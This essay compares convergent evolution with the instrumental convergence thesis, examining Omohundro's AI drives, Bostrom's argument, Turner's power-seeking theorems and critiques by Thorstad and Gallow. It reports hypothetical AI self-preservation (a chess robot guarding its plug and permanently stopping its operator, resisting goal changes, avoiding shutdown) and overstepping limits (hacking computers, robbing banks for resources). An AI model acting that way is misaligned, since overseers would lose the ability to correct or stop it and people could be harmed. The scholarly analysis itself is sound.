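# Convergent evolution as an analogy for instrumental convergence and power-seeking in AI

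## The two ideas being compared

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Instrumental convergence is a claim about intelligent agents, mainly artificial ones. The claim is that agents with very different goals will often pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and gathering resources, because those aims help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument about AI systems in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In both ideas, things with separate origins end up alike because they face similar problems. Very many kinds of living things also protect themselves and compete for resources, and some writers on AI take this as support for instrumental convergence. Others think the comparison misleads people about machines.

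### Convergence in biology

The camera eye is a standard example. Vertebrates and cephalopods (squid, octopuses and their relatives) both have eyes with a lens that casts an image onto a layer of light-sensitive cells. Biologists count this as convergence because the last common ancestor of the two groups had no image-forming eye, as *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* explains. The two eyes are built differently. Light reaches the photoreceptors directly in a squid, but has to cross several layers of cells first in a vertebrate, because the vertebrate retina is back to front. The vertebrate retina also contains extra nerve cells that process the signal before it goes to the brain.

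Powered flight has evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs (extinct flying reptiles), birds and bats. The likeness is looser here, because the means of flying vary a good deal. *Comparative Biologists and Aerospace Engineers* cites the differences among flying animals, and between them and aircraft, as evidence that there is no single way to fly.

Species can also share a trait through common descent, meaning they inherited it from the same ancestor. All living birds have feathers because their common ancestor had them, so the feathers of thousands of bird species count as one evolutionary origin, not thousands. Birds and bats each show both patterns. They inherited their forelimbs from a common ancestor, but that ancestor could not fly, and the two groups evolved wings separately. The philosophers Russell Powell and Carlos Mariscal give the usual test in *Convergent evolution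 as natural experiment* (2015): a similar trait in two lineages is convergent only if the lineages did not both inherit it continuously from their common ancestor.

The test matters because of what convergence is supposed to be evidence for. If two lineages start from different places, meet a similar problem and arrive at a similar solution, then the solution probably owes something to the problem itself and to the physics around it. Each independent origin works like a fresh run of an experiment. An inherited trait gives one run, however many species carry it. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a solution so widely useful that separate lineages keep arriving at it is a "good trick".)

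Independence comes in degrees, though. Even the eye did not evolve entirely independently in vertebrates and arthropods, because both start eye development with a gene, Pax-6, that they inherited from a common ancestor. Powell and Mariscal still think the eye is a valid example of convergence, because that judgement rests on the arrangement of the eye's parts, which Pax-6 does not determine. They are more doubtful about the *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean, which have repeatedly evolved similar body forms on separate islands. The lizards are closely related and develop in very similar ways, so the repetition may come from the developmental mechanisms they share. A few repetitions between distant lineages can therefore count for more as evidence than dozens within one family.

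They also warn that the more vaguely a trait is described, the more often it will turn up and the less anyone can learn from its recurrence. Insects have evolved a drum-like ear more than 20 times, and vertebrates evolved a similar one with quite different developmental machinery. That recurrence is informative because the trait is specific. We learn very little from organisms evolving some way of keeping a viable internal temperature, because it is almost certain that they will. "Self-preservation" and "resource acquisition" are also very broad descriptions, which is a limitation of the comparison with AI.

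### Omohundro's chess robot

The argument about AI depends on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve another goal. If someone saves money only to visit Japan, the money is an instrumental goal and the visit is a final goal, or closer to one.

Omohundro posted his paper in November 2007 and published it in a conference volume in February 2008. He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, even if their goals look harmless. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. In a March 2008 talk on the paper, later published as a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to succeed. The argument applies whether the system's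 builders use neural networks or theorem provers.

Economists represent such a system's preferences with a utility function, U, which gives each possible outcome a number. Since outcomes are uncertain, the system ranks its actions by expected utility:

EU(action) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome given action) × U(outcome)

It then takes the action with the highest total. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives a fuller version of the example, in which the robot's utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players.

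Suppose, for illustration, that the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on, and that there is a one-in-ten chance its operator will unplug it for good tonight. If it does nothing, it can expect to win 900 games. If it can prevent the unplugging by guarding the plug, and doing so takes up time in which it would have won five games, it can expect to win 995. The robot therefore guards the plug, even though its utility function contains no term for survival. The function contains no term for the operator's welfare either. Omohundro concludes that if the operator keeps trying to unplug the robot, it will have reason to stop the operator permanently.

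The robot has much the same reason to resist changes to its goal. Suppose the operator wants to alter it so that it also plays checkers. The robot has to judge this proposal by its current utility function, and a future with some checkers would have less chess. Omohundro also imagines a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist persuades to burn books. The altered agent would work against everything the original cared about. He allows three exceptions, all of which he regards as odd cases. A utility function might refer to itself in some peculiar way, or take up so much storage that parts of it are worth deleting. Or an agent might gain by visibly adopting a taste for revenge, since that would make its threats credible.

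A chess-playing robot benefits from more resources because chess takes computing power and money buys chess books and tutors. If winning is its only goal, it has no reason to prefer honest ways of getting computing power or money, so its options include breaking into computers and robbing banks. Omohundro says that more space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal. He uses the same reasoning to derive drives to copy oneself and to improve one's own algorithms.

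How much of this should one accept? The arithmetic is hard to fault. The weight rests on two assumptions about the robot.

One assumption in Omohundro's argument is that the AI behaves, at least roughly, as a maximiser of expected utility. He defends this with a theorem from economics, which says that an agent that does not behave this way can lose resources for nothing in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles. Rivals in a market can profit from such flaws, and so can competing species, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to also remove flaws that nobody is yet exploiting. But the theorem only describes how a coherent agent behaves, and does not show that any particular machine is or will become one. In the talk, he proceeds "on the assumption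 that all AIs want to be rational".

The other assumption is that the robot's planning includes the plug. An ordinary chess program searches only through board positions, none of which contains an operator or a power cable. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes this its main objection, arguing that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so it makes no sense to expect more computing power to lead the program outside that space. This seems right about chess programs, but it doesn't apply to the robot in the thought experiment, which by stipulation knows that it is a machine in a room and can act on the room. The objection does show that the thought experiment's argument covers only systems that plan over the wider world, including themselves. The post goes on to consider programs with a wider search space.

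Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In an essay on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, he added that the drives are economic: a system can go against one, but it will then achieve its goal less well. Bostrom found the word short and evocative but disliked its connotations. People feel their drives and can sometimes resist them through willpower, and nothing in the argument implies that an AI would feel anything similar. He pointed out that most people in modern societies have good instrumental reason to file a tax return, since trouble with the authorities would interfere with much else they want, yet no one would say they have a drive to file one.

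Omohundro and Bostrom differ over the word, and they also take opposite approaches to biology. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) applies the drives to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including companies, insect hives and bacteria. He says it is especially easy to see why evolution rewards reproduction, but he does not restrict the drives to evolved systems. On this view, the same rule applies to an animal and a chess robot.

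### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He first argues that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. This seems to make a very intelligent machine quite unpredictable, since its final goal could be almost anything.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five such values. The table gives his reason for each and a limit he puts on it.

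| Instrumental value | Why it serves most final goals | Where the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can act later to bring its goal about. | Software that can copy itself exactly may have little need of any one copy. |
| Goal-content integrity | An agent will keep working towards its present goals only if it still has them. | Others may deal with an agent more readily if it adopts a new goal, such as keeping its word. |
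| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions, whatever the decisions are for. | Learning costs time and effort, and good advice may be available from others. |
| Technological perfection | Better technology gets more of what the agent values out of the same inputs. | Developing and learning to use a technology can cost more than it returns. |
| Resource acquisition | An agent with mature technology can turn matter and energy to almost any project. | Without cheap technology, or against equal rivals, expansion may not pay. |

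These are claims about reasons, and reasons can be outweighed. More intelligence, for example, is worth having only if it is useful enough to justify the resources it uses. Bostrom illustrates this with the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain, which it has less use for from then on.

Human behaviour can also mislead us into expecting AI to seek fewer resources than it would. People often accumulate wealth far beyond their bodily needs, and much of their motive is to gain status, mates, friends and influence. Bostrom thinks it entirely unwarranted to infer that an AI without these social motives would stop at some modest level, because extra resources would still give it more computation and stronger defences. Even an AI whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly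 that it had really made 32. This example assumes that checking sacrifices nothing the AI cares about and that the AI maximises expected utility, however small the gain.

### An alien, and three ways to predict a machine

Before he reaches the thesis, Bostrom warns against reading human motives into machines. He borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazine covers showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as though a creature with a wholly different evolutionary history would be attracted to human women. Bostrom adds that an AI's motives could be far less human-like than such an alien's. He assumes the alien evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury, predators and offspring, and, if it belonged to a social species, perhaps about free-riders and its reputation. An AI need not care intrinsically about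 any of these, and its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

The word "intrinsically" limits the passage to final goals, so it rules out inferring those goals in machines from evolved creatures but doesn't address instrumental goals. An alien might avoid injury because its ancestors survived by doing so, while a sand-counting machine might avoid damage because it couldn't count sand if it were broken. An observer could see the same behaviour in both and wrongly give it the same explanation.

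Bostrom offers three ways to predict what a very intelligent machine would want:

- *Design.* If its makers can reliably give it the goal they choose, it will pursue that goal.
- *Inheritance.* If they build it directly from a human template, for instance by copying a brain in fine detail, it may keep the motives of the human, though the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.
- *Convergent instrumental reasons.* Even someone who knows little about its final goals can ask what would be useful for most of the goals it might have. This works better the more intelligent the machine is, because a more intelligent machine is likelier to see what is useful.

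Two items on this list have counterparts in biology. Inheritance from a human template corresponds to common descent, and convergent instrumental reasons correspond to convergent evolution. The second match is inexact, because a lineage acquires its traits through selection over many generations, while Bostrom's agent works out for itself what it needs. His argument doesn't depend on ancestry or natural selection, and neither do the theorems on power-seeking that Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved. The question is therefore what biology can add to the thesis or take away from it.

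## The case that evolved drives tell us something about AI

### Good tricks and costly mistakes

Eyesight is useful in nearly every environment, and lineages with very different histories have repeatedly evolved it, which makes it what Dennett calls a "good trick." The philosopher John Danaher used this idea to explain Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis in a 2014 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Organisms live in many different environments and AI systems could have many different goals, but in both cases a few means are so widely useful that very different organisms or systems will tend to arrive at them. Danaher therefore thinks even superintelligent AIs are likely to find good tricks, and he proposes the instrumental values on Bostrom's list as candidates.

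Omohundro argues that animals and machines are under the same pressures, which doesn't follow from calling both things good tricks. His reason is that markets and natural selection both push agents towards rationality, meaning the consistent pursuit of their goals. In a market, a trader can offer an inconsistent rival bets that the rival will accept individually but that together guarantee the rival a loss. In nature, cuckoos exploit birds that will feed whatever chick is in the nest, and some of those birds have evolved to recognise a cuckoo's egg and throw it out.

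*Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), a book chapter by Omohundro of Self-Aware Systems, adds that an irrational habit can persist as long as no competitor has evolved to exploit it, so people are closer to rational in situations that were common in our evolutionary past. If Omohundro is right that a self-improving AI would fix its flaws without waiting for a competitor, animals only roughly approximate the agents he describes, and the drives should be clearer in machines than in nature.

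This supports a likeness in competence but not yet in drives, since an agent could be perfectly consistent in pursuing almost anything. The chapter's argument for a likeness in drives rests on physics. The resources that help with almost any goal are limited, and an agent cannot use the same ones for two activities. Anything with a goal therefore has reason to acquire them, keep them and avoid wasting them. According to the chapter, the resulting drives appear in animals, people, corporations and political groups, at least where their goals are simple. Even insects whose behaviour is entirely pre-programmed are expert at avoiding predators.

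### One goal in many environments

Danaher himself points out a gap in the comparison. He treats natural selection, figuratively, as having one overarching goal, the survival of genotypes, which organisms pursue in many environments. Bostrom's thesis is broader because it covers agents that may differ in their final goals as well as their environments.

Recurrence in nature shows that a means is useful across environments, but Bostrom's argument requires it to be useful across final goals. If biologists found animals hoarding food in every desert, forest and sea, they would have excellent evidence that hoarding helps animals leave descendants in all those places. They would have no direct evidence about whether it helps with other goals, such as counting sand or proving theorems.

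Omohundro's longer list of examples includes corporations, which pursue profit, and people, who pursue many things besides reproduction. Their goals differ, but their drives may share an origin, because people are evolved animals and people run corporations. A company that fights off a takeover, for example, may do so because its directors want to keep their jobs. Its self-preservation is therefore a poor candidate for an independent origin by the test biologists use for convergence.

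A better way to narrow the gap is to ask why a trait helps. A squirrel's store of nuts helps because it supplies energy later, and energy is useful for many goals besides reproduction. A peacock's tail helps because peahens choose mates by it, which gives us no reason to expect anything similar in a machine that proves theorems. Such explanations let a defender of the analogy say which traits should carry over to other goals. The argument then rests mainly on the explanation, but the trait's recurrence is still a useful check on it. Evolution has run a very large number of trials with one goal, and if reasoning about useful means gave wrong answers there, we should trust it less elsewhere.

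### Which drives arose more than once

Food storage is the clearest case of a resource drive with several origins. *Evolutionary drivers of caching behaviour in corvids* (Daw, Beheim and Wascher, 2025) reports that it has evolved repeatedly among both vertebrates and invertebrates. Acorn woodpeckers keep granaries, and tayras, which are relatives of the weasel, hoard fruit while it ripens. *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* distinguishes two methods. Bees and hamsters carry food to a central store that they can defend, while many birds that couldn't defend such a store hide each item in a different place, so that a thief who finds one doesn't get the rest. Bees, hamsters and birds are very unlikely to have all inherited hoarding from their last common ancestor. Storing food is also a much more specific behaviour than "acquiring resources", so its recurrence is more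 informative.

Hoarding isn't universal, though, even among close relatives. Most species in the tit family store large amounts of food in autumn, and small groups then defend a large territory around it through the winter. Great tits and blue tits are similar in size and also forage in trees, but they store nothing (Brodin 2025, *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*). They survive as generalists and do especially well in gardens and city parks.

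The evidence on territoriality is weaker. *Ancestrality and evolution of trait syndromes in finches (Fringillidae)* arranges finches along a gradient, from solitary species that stay in one place and defend a territory to gregarious ones that move around and defend very little. So much variation within one family suggests that territorial behaviour changes fairly readily as species diverge, but it doesn't show how many times the behaviour arose independently. The variation fits the view that a territory is worth defending only in some circumstances.

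Every living thing maintains itself, but this is weak evidence of convergence. All known life descends from a common ancestor, which must already have been able to maintain and copy itself. If later organisms inherited these abilities, their presence in millions of species counts as one origin, not as convergence. The sample is also biased, because any lineage that couldn't maintain and copy itself would have died out. We would therefore find these abilities in every surviving lineage whether or not they were useful for anything else. Some methods of self-protection, however, did evolve independently. Snails and tortoises, for example, both have shells but did not inherit them from a shelled ancestor.

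The biological evidence for convergence is stronger for storing food than for staying alive. This complicates the comparison, because self-preservation is the drive that people worry about most in AI.

The record on intelligence is mixed too. Bostrom's example of the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain once it has settled on a rock, shows that an animal can have more brain than it can use. Omohundro's chapter similarly suggests that for insects with simple ways of life, the drawbacks of a bigger brain may outweigh the benefits. It is hard to say what would count as keeping one's goals in most animals, and people do it only sometimes. Danaher notes that smokers who want to quit set up incentives to control their future selves, but Bostrom observes that people also decide to have children even when they expect this to change what they value.

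### Animals that die to reproduce

Some animals do the opposite of protecting themselves. In five North American species of Pacific salmon, the females and most of the males die after spawning. Biologists call breeding only once semelparity. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, count around 5,000 species in which at least one sex breeds only once, or about 0.5% of named animal species. Among salmon and their relatives, those that breed once use more than 70% of their energy reserves to do so, compared with less than 60% for those that breed repeatedly.

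In some of these animals, death is part of normal development rather than simply the result of exhaustion. Male antechinuses, which are small insect-eating marsupials, mate over a few days when they are about 11 months old and die within two or three weeks. Every male dies, however many times he has mated, unless he has been castrated. Rising testosterone at maturity sets off a hormonal process that shuts down his immune system and breaks down his tissues. Meanwhile, he can keep mating and searching for mates without eating or sleeping.

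Honeybees provide two more examples. A drone loses part of his abdomen while mating and dies of the injury. A worker that stings a mammal usually dies because her barbed sting stays in the skin and tears out of her body. Workers rarely have offspring of their own. They help raise the queen's offspring, which are their close relatives, so a worker that dies defending the hive can still help pass on genes like hers.

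Several of these arrangements are also convergent. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez report that breeding only once has evolved at least seven times in male spiders and at least three times among the females of one family of earwigs. In one Japanese earwig, the young eat their mother and survive poorly if they can't. If repeated evolution is evidence that hoarding is useful, it is also evidence that dying is useful under the right conditions.

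### What an adult's survival is worth

Biologists can state the right conditions fairly precisely. In 1954 the ecologist Lamont Cole compared two imaginary plants. One produces 11 offspring and then dies. The other produces 10 offspring every year and lives forever. After a year, each short-lived plant has left 11 offspring, and each immortal plant has become 11 plants, counting itself. The two populations grow equally fast, so immortality is worth just one extra offspring a year. Cole wondered why any plant would evolve to live longer than a year. *Life History Trade-Offs* (2020) explains that the puzzle depends on the unlikely assumption that every offspring survives its first year.

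Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, solved the puzzle by letting adults and young have different chances of survival. Let c be the share of young that survive their first year and P the chance that an adult survives from one year to the next. A plant that breeds once has B₁ offspring, and a plant that breeds every year has B₂ offspring each time. A year later, each plant has on average given rise to:

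- c × B₁ plants, if it breeds once;
- c × B₂ + P plants, if it breeds every year.

Breeding once is better when the first number is larger. Subtracting c × B₂ from both and dividing by c gives the condition, which Brown University course notes derive in slightly different symbols:

B₁ − B₂ > P/c

An adult's yearly survival is therefore worth P/c extra offspring. Suppose an adult has an even chance of surviving the year, so P = 0.5. If only one in a hundred young survives, c is 0.01, and the adult would need to produce 50 more offspring to make up for its death. If half the young survive, it would need only one more. Hughes (2017), in *Between semelparity and iteroparity*, concludes that, in general, repeated breeding has the advantage when adults survive more reliably than juveniles.

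Few salmon eggs survive to become adults, which alone would make the adult's life valuable. But P is also small, because a salmon that lived would have to return to the sea and then make the journey upriver again. If one in 50 managed it, and one egg in a hundred survived, the parent's survival would be worth two eggs, and sockeye lay hundreds. These figures are illustrative, and the formula ignores the years a salmon takes to mature. Comparisons between species fit this explanation. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez describe research in which freshwater relatives of salmon with short migrations bred repeatedly, while species with long and risky journeys from the sea bred once and had the largest eggs.

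The same explanation doesn't work for the male antechinus. Females live in the same places, share nests with the males and can survive to breed in a second year, so the environment doesn't rule out survival for males. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez attribute the males' deaths to competition to fertilise the same females. In terms of the formula, a large enough gain from an all-out effort can favour breeding once and dying, even if P/c isn't small.

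In all these cases survival serves reproduction, and selection favours sacrificing it when doing so leaves more descendants. We should expect this if survival is an instrumental goal. Danaher says that an AI would have reason to preserve itself until it had achieved its goal, or until it was certain that achieving the goal required its destruction. Omohundro says that a system would willingly sacrifice itself for another that was equally committed to its goal and could make better use of its resources, which resembles the worker bee's sacrifice. The chess robot should likewise let its operator unplug it if resisting would lose more games than it saved.

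I find this reply to the exceptions convincing as far as it goes.

The instrumental convergence thesis would be empty if its defenders counted every survival and every death as support for it. Life-history theory avoids this problem because biologists know that survival serves reproduction, so they can estimate P and c and predict which populations should breed only once. The instrumental convergence thesis applies to agents whose final goals we may know very little about. In that case, we can predict that there will be exceptions but not which agents they will be.

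### Rivals of similar power

In nature, competition from other organisms limits how many resources an organism can gather. Bostrom expects unlimited acquisition mainly from a "singleton", a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals. Such an agent could send out self-copying probes using few resources and keep expanding for as long as physics allowed. He is more cautious about agents that compete with others of similar power, because expansion may not benefit them. For example, a latecomer has nothing left to colonise if the others have already taken everything within reach. He adds that strategic considerations among powerful agents may qualify his examples in important ways that nobody fully understands.

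Omohundro's chapter gives one reason for restraint. An agent with a large enough advantage can take what another has. When agents are more evenly matched, neither can take over the other and a fight wastes both sides' resources, so each has reason to accept an arrangement that keeps the peace.

Organisms nearly always have rivals of roughly equal power, if only members of their own species. A group of tits defending a winter territory stops enlarging it partly because a larger territory has more border to defend against other birds. Such restraint is poor evidence that an AI without equals would be restrained, since it would lack one of the birds' main reasons for stopping. Animals are a better guide to a world with many AI systems of roughly equal power. In that world, we would expect from the biological record that AI systems would keep stores and defend territories, with considerable variation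 in which ones did so.

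## Deriving power-seeking without biology: the theorems of Turner and colleagues

Evolution tests which means serve one goal in many environments. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues used mathematics to do the reverse, fixing an environment and varying the goal. They mention convergent evolution once, as a parallel from another field, alongside an economic theory about paths of accumulation and the finding that image-recognition networks reliably learn to detect edges. Some critics had suggested that fears of power-seeking machines come from imagining machines as people. Turner and colleagues reply that the tendency they prove comes from the structure of environments, "not from anthropomorphism".

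### A measure of power

Turner and colleagues use the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training an AI system by rewarding it). The model has a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the most reward possible. The model gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient.

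Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and define it as follows:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R(s) is the reward for being there, V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would earn from s onwards, and E is the average over a range of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into a weighted average of future rewards, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

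In their small example, an agent can leave its starting state in three ways, none of which it can reverse. One leads to permanent shutdown, one to a pair of states on the left, and one to a pair on the right. In the right-hand pair, the agent can stay in either state indefinitely. In the left-hand pair, it can stay in the lower state, but if it visits the upper one, it must return to the lower one at the next step. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

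| State | What the agent can do from there | POWER | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Nothing but stay | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Lower left | Stay, or visit the upper state every other step | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| Lower right | Settle in whichever state pays more | 2/3 | 0.67 |

After shutdown, the agent receives the same reward forever, a random number between 0 and 1 that averages 1/2. On the right, the agent can choose the larger of two such numbers at every step, which averages 2/3. On the left, it can choose the larger of two at the next step, but the step after that always puts it in the lower state, where the reward averages 1/2. The left-hand formula is the weighted average of these alternating steps.

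### Shuffling the rewards

These figures depend on which reward functions one averages over. If the only reward function included were one that rewarded being shut down, the shutdown state would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for a result that holds whichever reward function one starts with.

A reward function that gives 1 in both left-hand states and 0 everywhere else favours going left. Swapping the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right produces a function that favours going right. The same swap works on every function that favours the left, because the right side contains a copy of the left, so the agent can do anything there that it could do on the left. Different functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many functions favour the right as the left.

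Some reward functions favour going right both before and after the swap. Suppose a patient agent gets a reward of 10 in the upper right state, 8 in the upper left state and nothing elsewhere. It goes right. After the swap, it gets 8 in the upper right state and 10 in the upper left, but it still goes right, because 8 at every step is worth more than 10 at every second step.

"Most reward functions" has a special meaning in these theorems. If we take any reward function and list every function made by shuffling its rewards among the states, at least as many functions on the list favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. This count gives every shuffle equal weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some of these functions than others.

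The result is not true by definition, even though any agent with a goal would like to be better able to achieve it. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is twice as likely to be optimal, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals in that environment.

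### Shutdown and Pac-Man

The swap requires one part of the environment to contain an exact copy of another. This demanding condition is easier to meet if the agent maximizes only its average reward over an unlimited future (γ = 1), because then only where it could end up matters. Turner and colleagues prove that such an agent tends not to end up in any particular state where it could stay for ever, as long as there are other such states.

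This applies to trivial cases. A robot will tend not to stay forever on one given spot in a room, although it may cross that spot on its way somewhere else. An agent can't leave shutdown once it enters, so one that tends to end up elsewhere must tend to avoid shutdown completely. In the small example with random rewards, shutdown is the best place to end up less than a quarter of the time, because the agent could instead stay forever in any of three other states.

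Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules of movement but dropping its usual score. If a ghost is just to the left, moving left leads immediately to a "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour not moving left, even though few of them resemble the real score.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) reduces a game of Pac-Man to three endings: the ghost kills Pac-Man, he finishes with a cherry, or he finishes with an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death has the highest value in two of them, and one of the fruits does in the other four.

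POWER covers much more than power over people, so the same reasoning also predicts harmless behaviour. For example, a robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to smash the vase straight away, because smashing it removes options.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

The proofs cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but not gathering resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that the optimal policies of very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents. They also say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER would disempower others, so the proofs leave a large gap for anyone worried about AI taking control from people.

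Turner and colleagues also note that their theorems assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, and a policy that is exactly optimal. In most real tasks, the agent observes only part of the environment, and trained systems are rarely optimal. They add that AI designers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them blindly. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to more realistic cases, but state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

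Turner and Tadepalli replace the assumption of optimality with retargetability, which means that changing a decision procedure's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that, for every setting that leads Pac-Man to his death, n different shuffles of it lead him to survive, and that no two of the resulting settings are the same. Then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. This result covers procedures that maximise utility, procedures that pick an ending at random and some that learn by trial and error, but not a procedure that does the same thing whatever its settings.

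Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items from many rooms. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards cannot retarget it, or redirect it, to another room. An algorithm that explores further can be retargeted. If a key in the first room is worth more than a sword in a later room, the agent may stay there. If the two values are swapped, it will leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable. If so, sufficiently capable methods would produce power-seeking agents under most reward functions.

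However, the tendency to survive depends heavily on what the settings redirect. Suppose four of the player's five opening moves lead to death. The player will usually die if the procedure picks the first move by the reward attached to that move, but will usually survive if it picks a distant outcome and works out how to reach it. The theorems therefore support a tendency to survive only in systems that choose actions for their later results, much as Omohundro's argument applies only to a robot that can plan to avoid being unplugged.

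Turner has also come to doubt an assumption behind the original paper, that a reward function fairly describes what a trained agent wants. Turner and Tadepalli note that rewards in training change a network's behaviour without necessarily making it aim at reward. We may therefore learn little about the goals of trained systems by counting reward functions. Turner now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI alignment, though he still finds the later theorems informative about systems that choose by outcomes they care about, such as the number of diamonds or paperclips that will result.

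### Useful goals and pursued goals

Even if power would help with most goals, it doesn't follow that most agents would pursue it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

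- Some things would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- They are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The argument that AI could be an existential threat depends on the last claim, which is much the strongest. Thorstad thinks the shutdown result suggests that an AI system already pursuing a catastrophic goal would resist being turned off. It doesn't show that the system would have such a goal, since an agent could also seek POWER to benefit humanity or save the whales.

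In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) adds that an agent may have many final goals, including respect for what people want. Staying switched on could help with one of these and conflict with another. To predict what the agent will do, we would need to know its goals and how much weight it gives each.

Thorstad also offers a counterexample in which designers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network, and all it does there is something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere in the small example. By the theorem, most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland.

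If this conclusion is correct, the agent is easy to make safe. A critic would probably object that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number.

The theorems' conclusion can still be defended without the theorems. An agent that wants to win chess tournaments or make paperclips can't do so from inside Dreamland or after shutdown, so it has reason to avoid both, however many states each contains. This argument seems right, but it is essentially Omohundro's original one, and it assumes that the agent's goal concerns the outside world.

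Thorstad's other main objection is to the shuffling. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If these values were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Likewise, if training pushes an AI system's goals in a particular direction, we can learn little about what it will do from the other goals it might have had in principle.

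Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They present the count as a guide to what to expect from an arbitrary reward function when we have no other information, and they accept that we do have some. A defender could add that training is imperfect, and that a system whose goals are slightly wrong might still gain by resisting correction. Thorstad agrees that goals will often be slightly wrong, but argues that a system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea is not a threat to humanity. The disagreement is therefore about how badly training might go wrong, which the theorems don't model.

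### What random goals do and don't predict

Suppose we set this objection aside and treat an AI system's goals as random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds that even then we can predict less than Bostrom suggests. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia who can care about anything, including how an outcome comes about. In a one-off choice between two actions, her random desires are equally likely to favour either. When she has more options, or more choices to make later, he finds three biases.

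Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. The expected value of an uncertain action averages over many outcomes, some she likes and some she doesn't, so it tends to be middling. An action with a predictable result is more likely to be either the best or the worst available. In one illustration with three actions, she chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources or improving one's own mind leaves less to chance in general, and a disruptive agent might leave more to chance by surviving than by dying.

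In many choices, Sia is also more likely to keep her present desires than to change them, which supports one item on Bostrom's list. If she keeps them, she can later pick whichever prize she now prefers, while new desires might make her pick the other one.

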